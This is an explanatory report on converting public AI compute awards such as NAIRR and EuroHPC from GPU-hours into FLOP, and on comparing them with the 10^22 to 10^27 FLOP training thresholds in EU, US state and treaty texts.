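# Compute awards in public AI programs compared with the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP training thresholds

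## How GPU-hours are converted into FLOP

Several governments fund supercomputers full of AI chips and give researchers and companies time on them. The United States does this through the pilot of its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the European Union through the EuroHPC AI Factories, the United Kingdom through the AI Research Resource (AIRR), and Japan through ABCI. Projects apply through a call for proposals, and successful ones receive an award, which is a fixed amount of computing time that usually must be used by a deadline. Each call normally caps how much time one project may request (the award ceiling), and all awards come out of a common pool.

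Some laws and treaty proposals attach duties or prohibitions to training an AI model with more than a set amount of computation, typically 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, because the most capable models have tended to take the most computation to train. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. Public programs award compute in GPU-hours, so comparing an award with a threshold requires converting hours into FLOP. The conversion is a simple multiplication, but choosing the numbers to multiply is harder. A careless choice can change the result by a factor of two or, between the oldest and newest chips in these programs, about eight.

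### Why the programs count hours

Awards are usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the kind of chip that does most AI training, and a GPU-hour is the use of one GPU, of any model, for one hour. *SLURM GPU billing*, the accounting guide of Discoverer, a Bulgarian centre that hosts EuroHPC projects, defines a project's allocation as the total GPU time available to it and uses 5,000 GPU-hours in its examples. The University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn* describes an entry-level route that provides up to 10,000 GPU-hours, which the project must use within three months. Using all 10,000 in that time is equivalent to running four or five GPUs continuously.

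Other centres count node-hours. A node is one server, and the number of GPUs in it depends on the machine. LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, has four per node (LUMI, *GPU nodes*). Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, has six (Allen, Anchell and colleagues, *Aurora*, 2025), and Japan's ABCI 3.0 has eight (Takano, Takizawa and colleagues, *ABCI 3.0*, 2024).

Operators count GPU-hours because the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to nodes, logs which GPUs a job held and for how long. It does not record how much useful arithmetic the job did, and a project that leaves its GPUs idle uses up as many GPU-hours as one that runs them heavily for the same time. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) lists GPU-hours as a record of hardware occupancy and FLOP as a separate estimate of each model's computation. A legal threshold needs to be in FLOP,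 because a limit in GPU-hours would allow more computation every time a faster chip came out.

### The formula

To turn an award into FLOP, multiply the time by the speed of the hardware and then by the fraction of that speed which training achieves:

FLOP = GPUs per node × node-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

The first two terms multiply to give GPU-hours, so they aren't needed when an award is already stated in GPU-hours. The 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Peak FLOP/s is the manufacturer's figure for the most operations the chip can perform each second, and utilisation is the share of that peak a training run reaches.

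European regulators use the same calculation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the EU's AI Act applies to model developers. Their annex describes a "hardware-based approach", which multiplies the number of chips by duration in seconds, peak speed and average utilisation. Developers may use any method as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%.

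Most of the newer machines in these programs use Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips, which comes in versions called H100, H200 and GH200. Nvidia lists the H100's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic as 1,979 teraFLOP/s (a teraFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s), with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, written for users of its own cluster, explains that this figure assumes sparsity and halves without it. Sparsity here means that the chip skips numbers that are zero in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training has no such pattern, so the right figure is the "dense" one, 989 teraFLOP/s. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed because Nvidia changed only the memory, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The dense figure can be checked against ABCI 3.0, which Takano and colleagues rate at 6.22 exaFLOP/s (6.22 × 10^18 FLOP/s) at half precision across 6,128 H200s. That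 is about 1,015 teraFLOP/s per GPU, close to the dense figure and roughly half the sparse one.

With a utilisation of 40%, one Hopper GPU-hour gives

989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP.

The comparisons that follow use this conversion. Inverting it gives the GPU-hours needed for a training run of a given size.

| Training total | Hopper GPU-hours | Time on 1,000 Hopper GPUs |
|---|---|---|
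| 10^22 FLOP | about 7,000 | 7 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | about 700,000 | 29 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 7 million | 9 to 10 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 70 million | 8 years |

In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, did this kind of conversion for the NAIRR pilot. It multiplied each machine's speed by the hours set aside for AI projects, using dense 16-bit speeds where it could find them. It assumed full utilisation, which it calls uncommon and lists among the limits of its estimate. An estimate that assumes full utilisation is two and a half times as high as one that assumes 40% utilisation.

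### What a GPU-hour is worth on other chips

The programs also award time on older Nvidia chips and on chips from AMD and Intel. For the Nvidia A100, the generation before Hopper, *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) uses the manufacturer's datasheet peak of 312 teraFLOP/s. AMD lists a peak of 383 teraFLOP/s for the MI250X, the chip in LUMI. Cambridge's newest machine, Zenith, opened for early access in August 2026 with eight AMD MI355X GPUs in each node, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*. AMD rates the MI355X at about 2,517 teraFLOP/s without sparsity.

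The Intel Max 1550, which powers Aurora and Cambridge's earlier AI machine, Dawn, is harder to convert because its theoretical peak is well above what it reaches on Aurora. Intel lists 128 cores and 4,096 16-bit operations per core per clock tick, and Allen and colleagues give a top clock speed of 1.6 GHz. Together these imply a peak of about 839 teraFLOP/s. *AERIS* (2025), which describes training a weather model on Aurora, puts the peak at 458 teraFLOP/s as Argonne has configured the chips, and Allen and colleagues measured a median of about 420 on plain matrix multiplication, an easier task than training. Forty per cent of 839 would be 336, or four-fifths of that median. The 458 figure is therefore the better basis for estimating training throughput, at least until someone publishes comparable measurements for Dawn, and 839 is an upper limit.

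| Chip | Example of a machine | Dense 16-bit peak, teraFLOP/s | FLOP per GPU-hour at 40% | GPU-hours for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | Delta (US) | 312 | 4.5 × 10^17 | 22 million |
| AMD MI250X | LUMI (EU) | 383 | 5.5 × 10^17 | 18 million |
| Intel Max 1550, as on Aurora | Aurora (US) | 458 | 6.6 × 10^17 | 15 million |
| Intel Max 1550, nominal | – | 839 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 8.3 million |
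| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200, GH200) | ABCI 3.0 (Japan) | 989 | 1.4 × 10^18 | 7 million |
| AMD MI355X | Zenith (UK) | 2,517 | 3.6 × 10^18 | 2.8 million |

A GPU-hour on Zenith yields about as many FLOP as eight GPU-hours on an A100, so two awards of the same number of GPU-hours can provide very different amounts of compute. Most of the difference comes from the age of the hardware. AMD launched the MI250X in 2021, and each generation since has put more arithmetic units, especially for low-precision matrix multiplication, into what a centre still counts as one GPU. Node-hours vary even more, because the number of GPUs per node also differs. At 40% utilisation, a LUMI node-hour yields about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP and a Zenith node-hour about 2.9 × 10^19, thirteen times as much.

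Each MI250X in LUMI has two separate chips in one package. LUMI's scheduler and programming software treat each chip as a GPU, so they list eight GPUs per node. But LUMI's *Billing policy* defines a GPU-hour as one hour on a full MI250X, which makes a node-hour four GPU-hours. An award of LUMI GPU-hours therefore converts at the full 383 teraFLOP/s, as in the table. *Democratizing AI* (2025), which tested training software on the American supercomputer Frontier, instead reports speeds for each chip separately, at 191.5 teraFLOP/s. Mixing the two conventions would give a result wrong by a factor of two.

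### Counting from the model instead of the machine

A second method ignores the hardware. For a language model of the standard type, training takes roughly

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it is trained on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. The backward pass then works back through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six.

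A hypothetical model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, needs 6 × (2 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^11) = 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. At the reference conversion, that is about 840 Hopper GPU-hours, which a small award would easily cover.

The European Commission also accepts this method, and it is often the only one open to outsiders, who can find a model's size and token count more easily than its electricity use. It is an approximation that leaves out the attention mechanism, which compares each token with the others around it and needs more compute as the model reads longer texts at once. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, discussed below, puts attention at about 2% of total compute for its own training set-up. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) includes attention in its formula, and the attention term is 22% of the total for a model of 8 billion parameters reading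 passages of 8,192 tokens.

For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count. Both methods can be applied to an Italian model that Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) describe in *EngGPT2*. It has 16 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time, and was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 3 billion by 2.5 trillion gives 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Ciarfaglia and colleagues calculated 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP from the hardware, using about 250,000 A100 GPU-hours and the utilisation they had measured in each phase. The two figures differ by about a quarter, which is within the Commission's margin and tolerable when the thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

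### Utilisation

Utilisation is the term in the formula that most often has to be guessed. Engineers call it model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU, and it counts only the arithmetic that the model itself requires. Many training runs save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) excludes this repeated work from its MFU, and the European Commission lets developers leave it out of the legal total, so the engineering and regulatory measures agree on this point. MFU differs from the "GPU utilisation" that monitoring tools display, which is roughly the share of time the chip is doing anything at all and is usually much higher.

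No training run gets near 100% of a chip's advertised peak, because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, and software adds delays. Even simple matrix multiplication on a single chip, the most favourable workload, falls short of the peak. *Democratizing AI* measured 280 of the A100's 312 teraFLOP/s but only 125 of the 191.5 for half an MI250X, and it quotes an Nvidia benchmark guide that gives 813 of 989 for the GH200. A training run at 40% of the MI250X's advertised peak is therefore already achieving more than 60% of what the chip can deliver in practice, so the 40% in the table probably overstates the MI250X's throughput more than Hopper's.

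*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% utilization for Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on large clusters of H100s, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives "above 40%" as the target. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports 48–52% for the middle sizes of a family of Romanian language models, and noticeably less for the smallest and largest. However, those runs used four GPUs, so they had very little of the communication between servers that slows down large jobs.

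Other recent runs had far lower utilisation. Ciarfaglia and colleagues averaged 21% in the main phase of training on up to 512 A100s, with peaks of 31%, then 14% when they moved to longer texts and 8% in the phase after that. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, gives 21% on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, even after its engineers had optimised the run. Both models activate only part of their parameters for each token, which reduces arithmetic but requires a lot of memory and network capacity. Low utilisation is therefore unsurprising, and it may become normal if the design keeps spreading.

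A skilled team training a conventional model on good hardware gets about 40% utilization, and many holders of public awards will get less. The A100 row of the table would put the EngGPT2 run at 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, twice what its developers calculated. The European Commission's worked examples assume 50%, which would raise every figure here by a quarter. A high estimate has one advantage for comparison with the training thresholds, because an award that falls short of a threshold at 40% would fall further short at 20%.

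### Precision

Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less exact. For example, Intel lists 2,048 operations per clock tick for one core of the Max series in a reduced 32-bit format, 4,096 in 16-bit formats and 8,192 with 8-bit integers. Training tolerates lower precision fairly well, and the 16-bit format BF16 is a common choice because it covers the same range of magnitudes as full 32-bit numbers. The reference conversion assumes 16-bit arithmetic throughout.

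Developers can also train at precisions below 16-bit. AMD rates the MI355X at about 5,000 teraFLOP/s for 8-bit floating-point numbers and about 10,000 for 4-bit ones, two and four times its 16-bit speed. The European Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a model of a given size trained on a given number of tokens has the same legal total in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic but can reach it in fewer GPU-hours. A Zenith award could in principle yield up to four times the FLOP in the table, but the gain is smaller in practice because developers usually keep some parts of the calculation at higher precision and time spent waiting for data does not fall in proportion. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* measures its 4-bit runs against the chip's 16-bit peak and notes that utilisation on this definition can exceed 100%. Using a utilisation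 figure from a low-precision run therefore requires knowing which peak it refers to.

### Lost time

The formula treats every GPU-hour in the award as an hour of training, but some are lost when hardware fails. Allen and colleagues report that failure rates rise more than proportionally with a machine's size, and that Aurora's are in line with those of other large AI training systems. After a failure, the run has to restart from its last saved state and warm up again. In the Beam run, the warm-up after restarts lowered average utilisation from 21% to 18%, a loss of about a seventh.

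A job can also be billed for more GPU-hours than it uses. On LUMI's main GPU partition, a job that needs one chip is billed for all four in the node. On the smaller partitions, a job that uses half a chip but requests a large share of the node's memory is billed according to the memory.

The largest deduction is probably for the work around a training run. Teams use the same award to test their code, try out settings, make runs that they later abandon, and evaluate the results. Most of this does not count towards a legal threshold. The European Commission excludes evaluations and exploratory research whose only product is what the developers learned, but it counts the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including data the developers discard. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* gives an idea of the proportions in academic work. It used about 10,300 GPU-hours,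 close to the size of a British entry-level award, and spread nearly all of them across six training dataset sizes, with the largest taking 46% of the hours.

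## The training thresholds in law and treaty proposals

Lawmakers and treaty drafters have set training thresholds from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP, a 100,000-fold range. The laws require documentation, testing and incident reporting for training above their thresholds. Outright bans exist only in proposals, one of which would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP and another above 10^27. When comparing a public award with a threshold, it therefore matters a great deal which threshold is used and whether crossing it would bring obligations or a ban.

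### A draft treaty with lines at 10^22 and 10^24

The lowest thresholds come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long argued that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its governance team (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Anyone could train without permission below 10^22 FLOP (about 7,000 Hopper GPU-hours). Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the coalition's authorities would have to approve and monitor each run. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. No government has taken up the draft, and the team acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist.

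In a post explaining the figures, MIRI's team acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or even an AI that could do AI research by itself. Forecasters usually use scaling laws, which relate training compute to loss, the model's error in predicting text. The team argues that these laws do not settle the question, because it is hard to translate a given loss into real-world abilities and because the laws assume fixed algorithms and data quality, both of which are improving quickly. They compare the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake.

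They therefore put the ban below models that already exist and that they do not consider dangerous in the relevant sense. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. A training run at the 10^24 line would cost around a million dollars. Some of the margin allows for the one to two years they imagine passing before the agreement takes effect. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, so after two years 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 9 × 10^24 at the start, which is more than either model used.

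MIRI's team wanted the 10^22 threshold to be high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and low enough that monitors could inspect any important run. Monitors would probably check each run against a list of algorithms that existed before the treaty, because the draft also bans research into better ones. Runs above a higher threshold would be easier to detect, since 100,000 chips are much easier to notice than 1,000, but the team gave this little weight.

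### The European Union: 10^23 and 10^25

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act gives no compute figure for this category, so the European Commission's guidelines give an indicative one. Under the guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the category even if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP.

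Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts free and open-source models from most of the documentation requirements, which helps the many publicly funded projects that release their models openly.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market or society. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The open-source relief no longer applies. A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model does not pose systemic risks despite exceeding the threshold.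 The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users.

These duties have applied since August 2025, with a longer transition for models already on the market. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, which covers much academic work on public compute. The exemption is probably harder to claim once a team publishes a model for others to build products on.

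### The United States: 10^26

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the 10^26 threshold to American policy. It required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 because of concern about engineered pathogens. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, which is roughly 100,000 Hopper GPUs. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would take about a month to reach 10^26 operations.

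President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP. As far as the public record shows, no released model had crossed the order's main threshold while the order was in force.

California and New York have since adopted the 10^26 threshold. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, explains in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that amendments to the New York act brought it close to California's. Both define a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

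The California and New York laws also distinguish developers by revenue. Any developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York additionally requires these large developers to register with the state and pay towards the cost of oversight. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. New York has the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

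New York exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research, but Gluck finds no such exemption in California. A Californian university that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP could therefore be a frontier developer, and several universities have revenues well above $500 million.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is that large frontier developers must undergo an annual independent audit from 2028. No other state had required this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law's compute threshold is presumably also 10^26 FLOP, since it follows the Californian pattern.

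### Proposals to move the line or do without it

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported SB 53 and its 10^26 FLOP threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The American threshold would then match the European one.

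In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed capping training at 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which a finished system may run at 10^20 FLOP/s. The speed cap addresses a gap in training thresholds, since a developer can get more from a finished model by running it longer or in more copies. Aguirre and MIRI both want to prevent superintelligence, but his training limit is a thousand times MIRI's. It would allow runs larger than any that had been publicly documented when he wrote. MIRI's limit would have stopped most leading models of the previous two years.

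The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with any of several listed "precursor" traits. Keeping a training run small would not by itself exempt a developer. Congress has not passed the bill.

| Line, FLOP | Text | What it triggers | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
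| 10^22 | MIRI draft treaty | Approval and monitoring | Proposal |
| 10^23 | European Commission guidelines | Indicates a general-purpose model: documentation, copyright policy, data summary | In force |
| 10^23, biological data | Executive Order 14110 | Reporting to the US government | Rescinded January 2025 |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft treaty | Prohibition | Proposal |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk: notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports | In force |
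| 10^25 | Anthropic's recommendation | Would replace 10^26 as the line for large US developers | Proposal |
| 10^26 | Executive Order 14110 | Reporting to the US government | Rescinded January 2025 |
| 10^26 | California SB 53 | Transparency and incident reports; risk framework for large developers | In force |
| 10^26 | New York RAISE Act | As in California, plus registration of large developers | In force from 1 January 2027 |
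| 10^27 | Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | Prohibition | Proposal |

### What counts towards the total

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text, has traditionally used most of the compute in training. In post-training, developers adjust the model with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. A threshold that covered only pretraining would miss a growing share of training, but none of the laws in force is limited to pretraining.

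The AI Act counts the "cumulative" compute used for training, which, according to its preamble, includes fine-tuning as well as pretraining. California and New York also count both the original training run and later modifications. Scher and colleagues apply their limits to total training FLOP.

The rules differ when one organisation modifies another's model. Many holders of public awards do this by continuing to train an openly released model on, say, medical records or a less common language. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the modifier becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Its duties then cover only the modification, so it need only document, for instance, the changes and the new training data. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the modifier takes on the heavier systemic-risk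 duties.

Under the one-third rule, a modifier becomes a provider by using more than a third of the compute that trained the original model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute behind AI models, estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modifier would need about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. For a model trained with 10^23 FLOP, a modifier would need only about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 24,000 Hopper GPU-hours.

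Modifiers often cannot find out how much compute was used to train the original model. In that case, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present.

California has no equivalent of the EU's one-third threshold. Gluck summarises its definition of a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to do so. Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and adds 6 × 10^25 of its own. It would become a provider in the EU because it added more than a third of the original compute, but it would apparently not be a frontier developer in California because its own contribution is below 10^26.

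Statistics on training compute use narrower definitions than these laws. Epoch AI's figures for a model's training compute cover only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it. Its projections of model numbers count only models with a new training run above the threshold. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 therefore count as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3.

### How much compute current models use

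The most recent full list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP dates from mid-2025, when Epoch AI identified 33. Developers seldom publish training compute, so Epoch estimated it for some models from the parameter count and dataset size, and for others from the number of chips and the length of the training run. Where neither was public, it inferred compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

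That error matters near the 10^25 threshold because 12 of the 25 models with a numerical estimate were at or below 2.2 × 10^25, including the original GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25. The institute also could not rule out that another 22 models belonged on the list. The count of 33 is therefore approximate even for the date it covers, and the number in December 2026 must be considerably higher.

Only two models on that list had estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Grok-3 was at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4 was at 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate labeled "speculative". According to Epoch AI's overview of its findings as of September 2026, the largest known training run was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 was released in July 2025.

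Larger runs may well have taken place. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a frontier run would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026, starting from Grok 4. The hardware for such a run exists, since the largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. If a single run could use the whole site at 40% utilisation, it would pass 10^25 FLOP in about five hours and 10^26 in two days.

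Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that around 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and over 200 by 2030. Its alternative scenarios for 2027 ranged from about 10 to 80 models. Epoch AI assumed that investment and the number of developers near the frontier would keep growing roughly as before.

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them considerably less. These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, which gives reason to doubt that the best models sit at the top of this trend. McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude models need, IT之家 reported. The statement does not cover Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, but it suggests that the speculative estimate for that model is more likely to be too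 high than too low.

The word "most" allows for exceptions. In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP without contradicting the statement. Nesov's illustrative figure for Fable 5.0, 3 × 10^26 FLOP, is an outsider's guess. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the total includes post-training, which makes it broadly comparable with the way the laws count compute.

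### The dispute over compute as a measure

Critics of compute thresholds object that the relation between training compute and capability keeps changing. If the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that MIRI's team cites continues, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years and 10^24 in about four. A law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover the first developer to reach that capability but not later developers who reached it with more efficient methods.

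The largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Epoch AI concludes that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. Anthropic wants to lower it. Both positions make sense because they assume different purposes. A threshold meant to single out the few largest projects in the world has to rise as those projects grow, while one meant to catch every model above some level of danger has to fall as training becomes more efficient. A single number cannot serve both purposes for long, and none of the laws specifies a schedule for changing it.

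The laws allow for revision. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 figure without new legislation. California's Department of Technology may recommend changes to the definition of a frontier model, but the legislature has to enact them, while New York lets its regulator make rules directly, as Gluck notes.

Some evidence also suggests that compute is a weak guide to how models released at about the same time rank. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI's Grok 4, the largest run on record, did not seem markedly better to evaluators than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. One suspected reason is that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that other developers had made.

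Those improvements take a lot of compute, mostly in experiments to find which training methods work. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 likely took more compute than GPT-4.5 if the experiments are included, and cites a projected rise in OpenAI's spending on research compute from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Since the European total excludes most exploratory research, a developer can lower that total while using more compute on research.

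The main argument for compute thresholds is that a developer knows approximately how much compute a large training run will use before it begins, because it has to plan the run, reserve the chips and budget for the electricity. MIRI's team agrees that limits on capabilities would be better in principle, but a model's capabilities only become known after training, which may be too late if the model is dangerous. The AI Act also relies on this advance knowledge, since its two-week deadline for notification can start once a provider knows that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP, before the model does so.

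This is a good argument for using compute to decide who must notify a regulator or whose model deserves a closer look, but a much weaker one for treating everything below the line as safe. McCandlish accepts that compute remains an important basis for AI development, but wants regulation to also consider a model's actual capabilities and the speed of AI-assisted research. IT之家 reported that, according to McCandlish, relying on the 10^26 line alone had already left one incident, involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, outside the rules.

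Pretraining loss is one candidate for a better measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on common limits based partly on loss, and pass each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A lower loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so a limit on loss would not become outdated as algorithms improve, as a FLOP limit does. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, so limiting it could push developers to put more effort there, and it is easy to game. An outside inspector would also find it harder to check than a count of chips.

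The difficulty is more serious for a treaty than for a disclosure law, because a ban has to work against people who want to evade it. backslashN thought Anthropic's announcement was bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, since a smaller and possibly unmonitored cluster might now be enough to train a frontier model. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10^26 FLOP, and surpassing it would take more.

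MIRI's draft restricts algorithmic research as well as training, which would slow the decline in the compute needed to reach a given capability. MIRI still describes both of the draft's thresholds as gambles. A commenter on MIRI's post suggested that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence with the right algorithm. That is about 70 GPU-hours on a Hopper chip, which is too little for any inspectorate to police.

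## United States: the NAIRR pilot

The NAIRR pilot gives researchers and teachers time on machines that universities, national laboratories and companies already run; it has no supercomputer of its own. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research funder, launched it in January 2024 with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had supported about 900 research teams and educators by September 2026. Participants must work in the United States and make their results public, and they need other funding for salaries and all other research costs.

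NAIRR awards are small compared with the training thresholds. One of the larger documented awards, 200,000 A100 GPU-hours, comes to about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of 10^25. Applicants may ask for more, but many projects share the limited computing time that providers contribute.

### From request to award

Applicants write a proposal of under three pages that sets out the research goal, estimates the computing time and other resources needed, and explains why the team is ready to use them. According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), reviewers assess proposals about once a month. Each proposal has at least two reviewers, with the number depending on the size and complexity of the request. A matching committee with a representative from every provider then assigns each successful proposal to a machine, and may change the machine or the amount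 of time requested. Applicants hear within three months, and successful ones have twelve months to use the award. Projects under the pilot's first call, in 2024, were expected to finish in six months.

A team that has never used a given machine can ask for a Start-Up allocation, which lasts up to three months and takes about two weeks to approve. Projects selected for another track, Deep Partnerships, work closely with one provider, which sets its own deadlines and conditions.

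The 2024 version of the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* said there were "no defined upper limits" on a request, whether for one machine or several. This still appears to be the rule for ordinary research requests. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a set of training slides by Michael and Middelkoop from September 2025, mentions capped amounts only for Start-Up allocations. Dahan and colleagues' slides from January 2026 give no ceiling for research projects.

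The rule could change as NAIRR becomes permanent. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC). Bruch's announcement of the award does not mention request limits. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026) describes the Operations Center as still defining how the permanent resource will work.

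### What limits awards in practice

The most obvious limit is the supply of computing time. When NSF announced the first 35 projects in May 2024, its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said 50 had received positive reviews but the pilot did not yet have the resources for them (FedScoop, *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*). If a good proposal needs more time than its chosen machine has available, the pilot moves it to one or more other machines that can meet as much of the need as possible.

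Contributions also run out. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* page says the pilot may remove resources once projects have claimed all the available time. The training slides from September 2025 and January 2026 both listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause".

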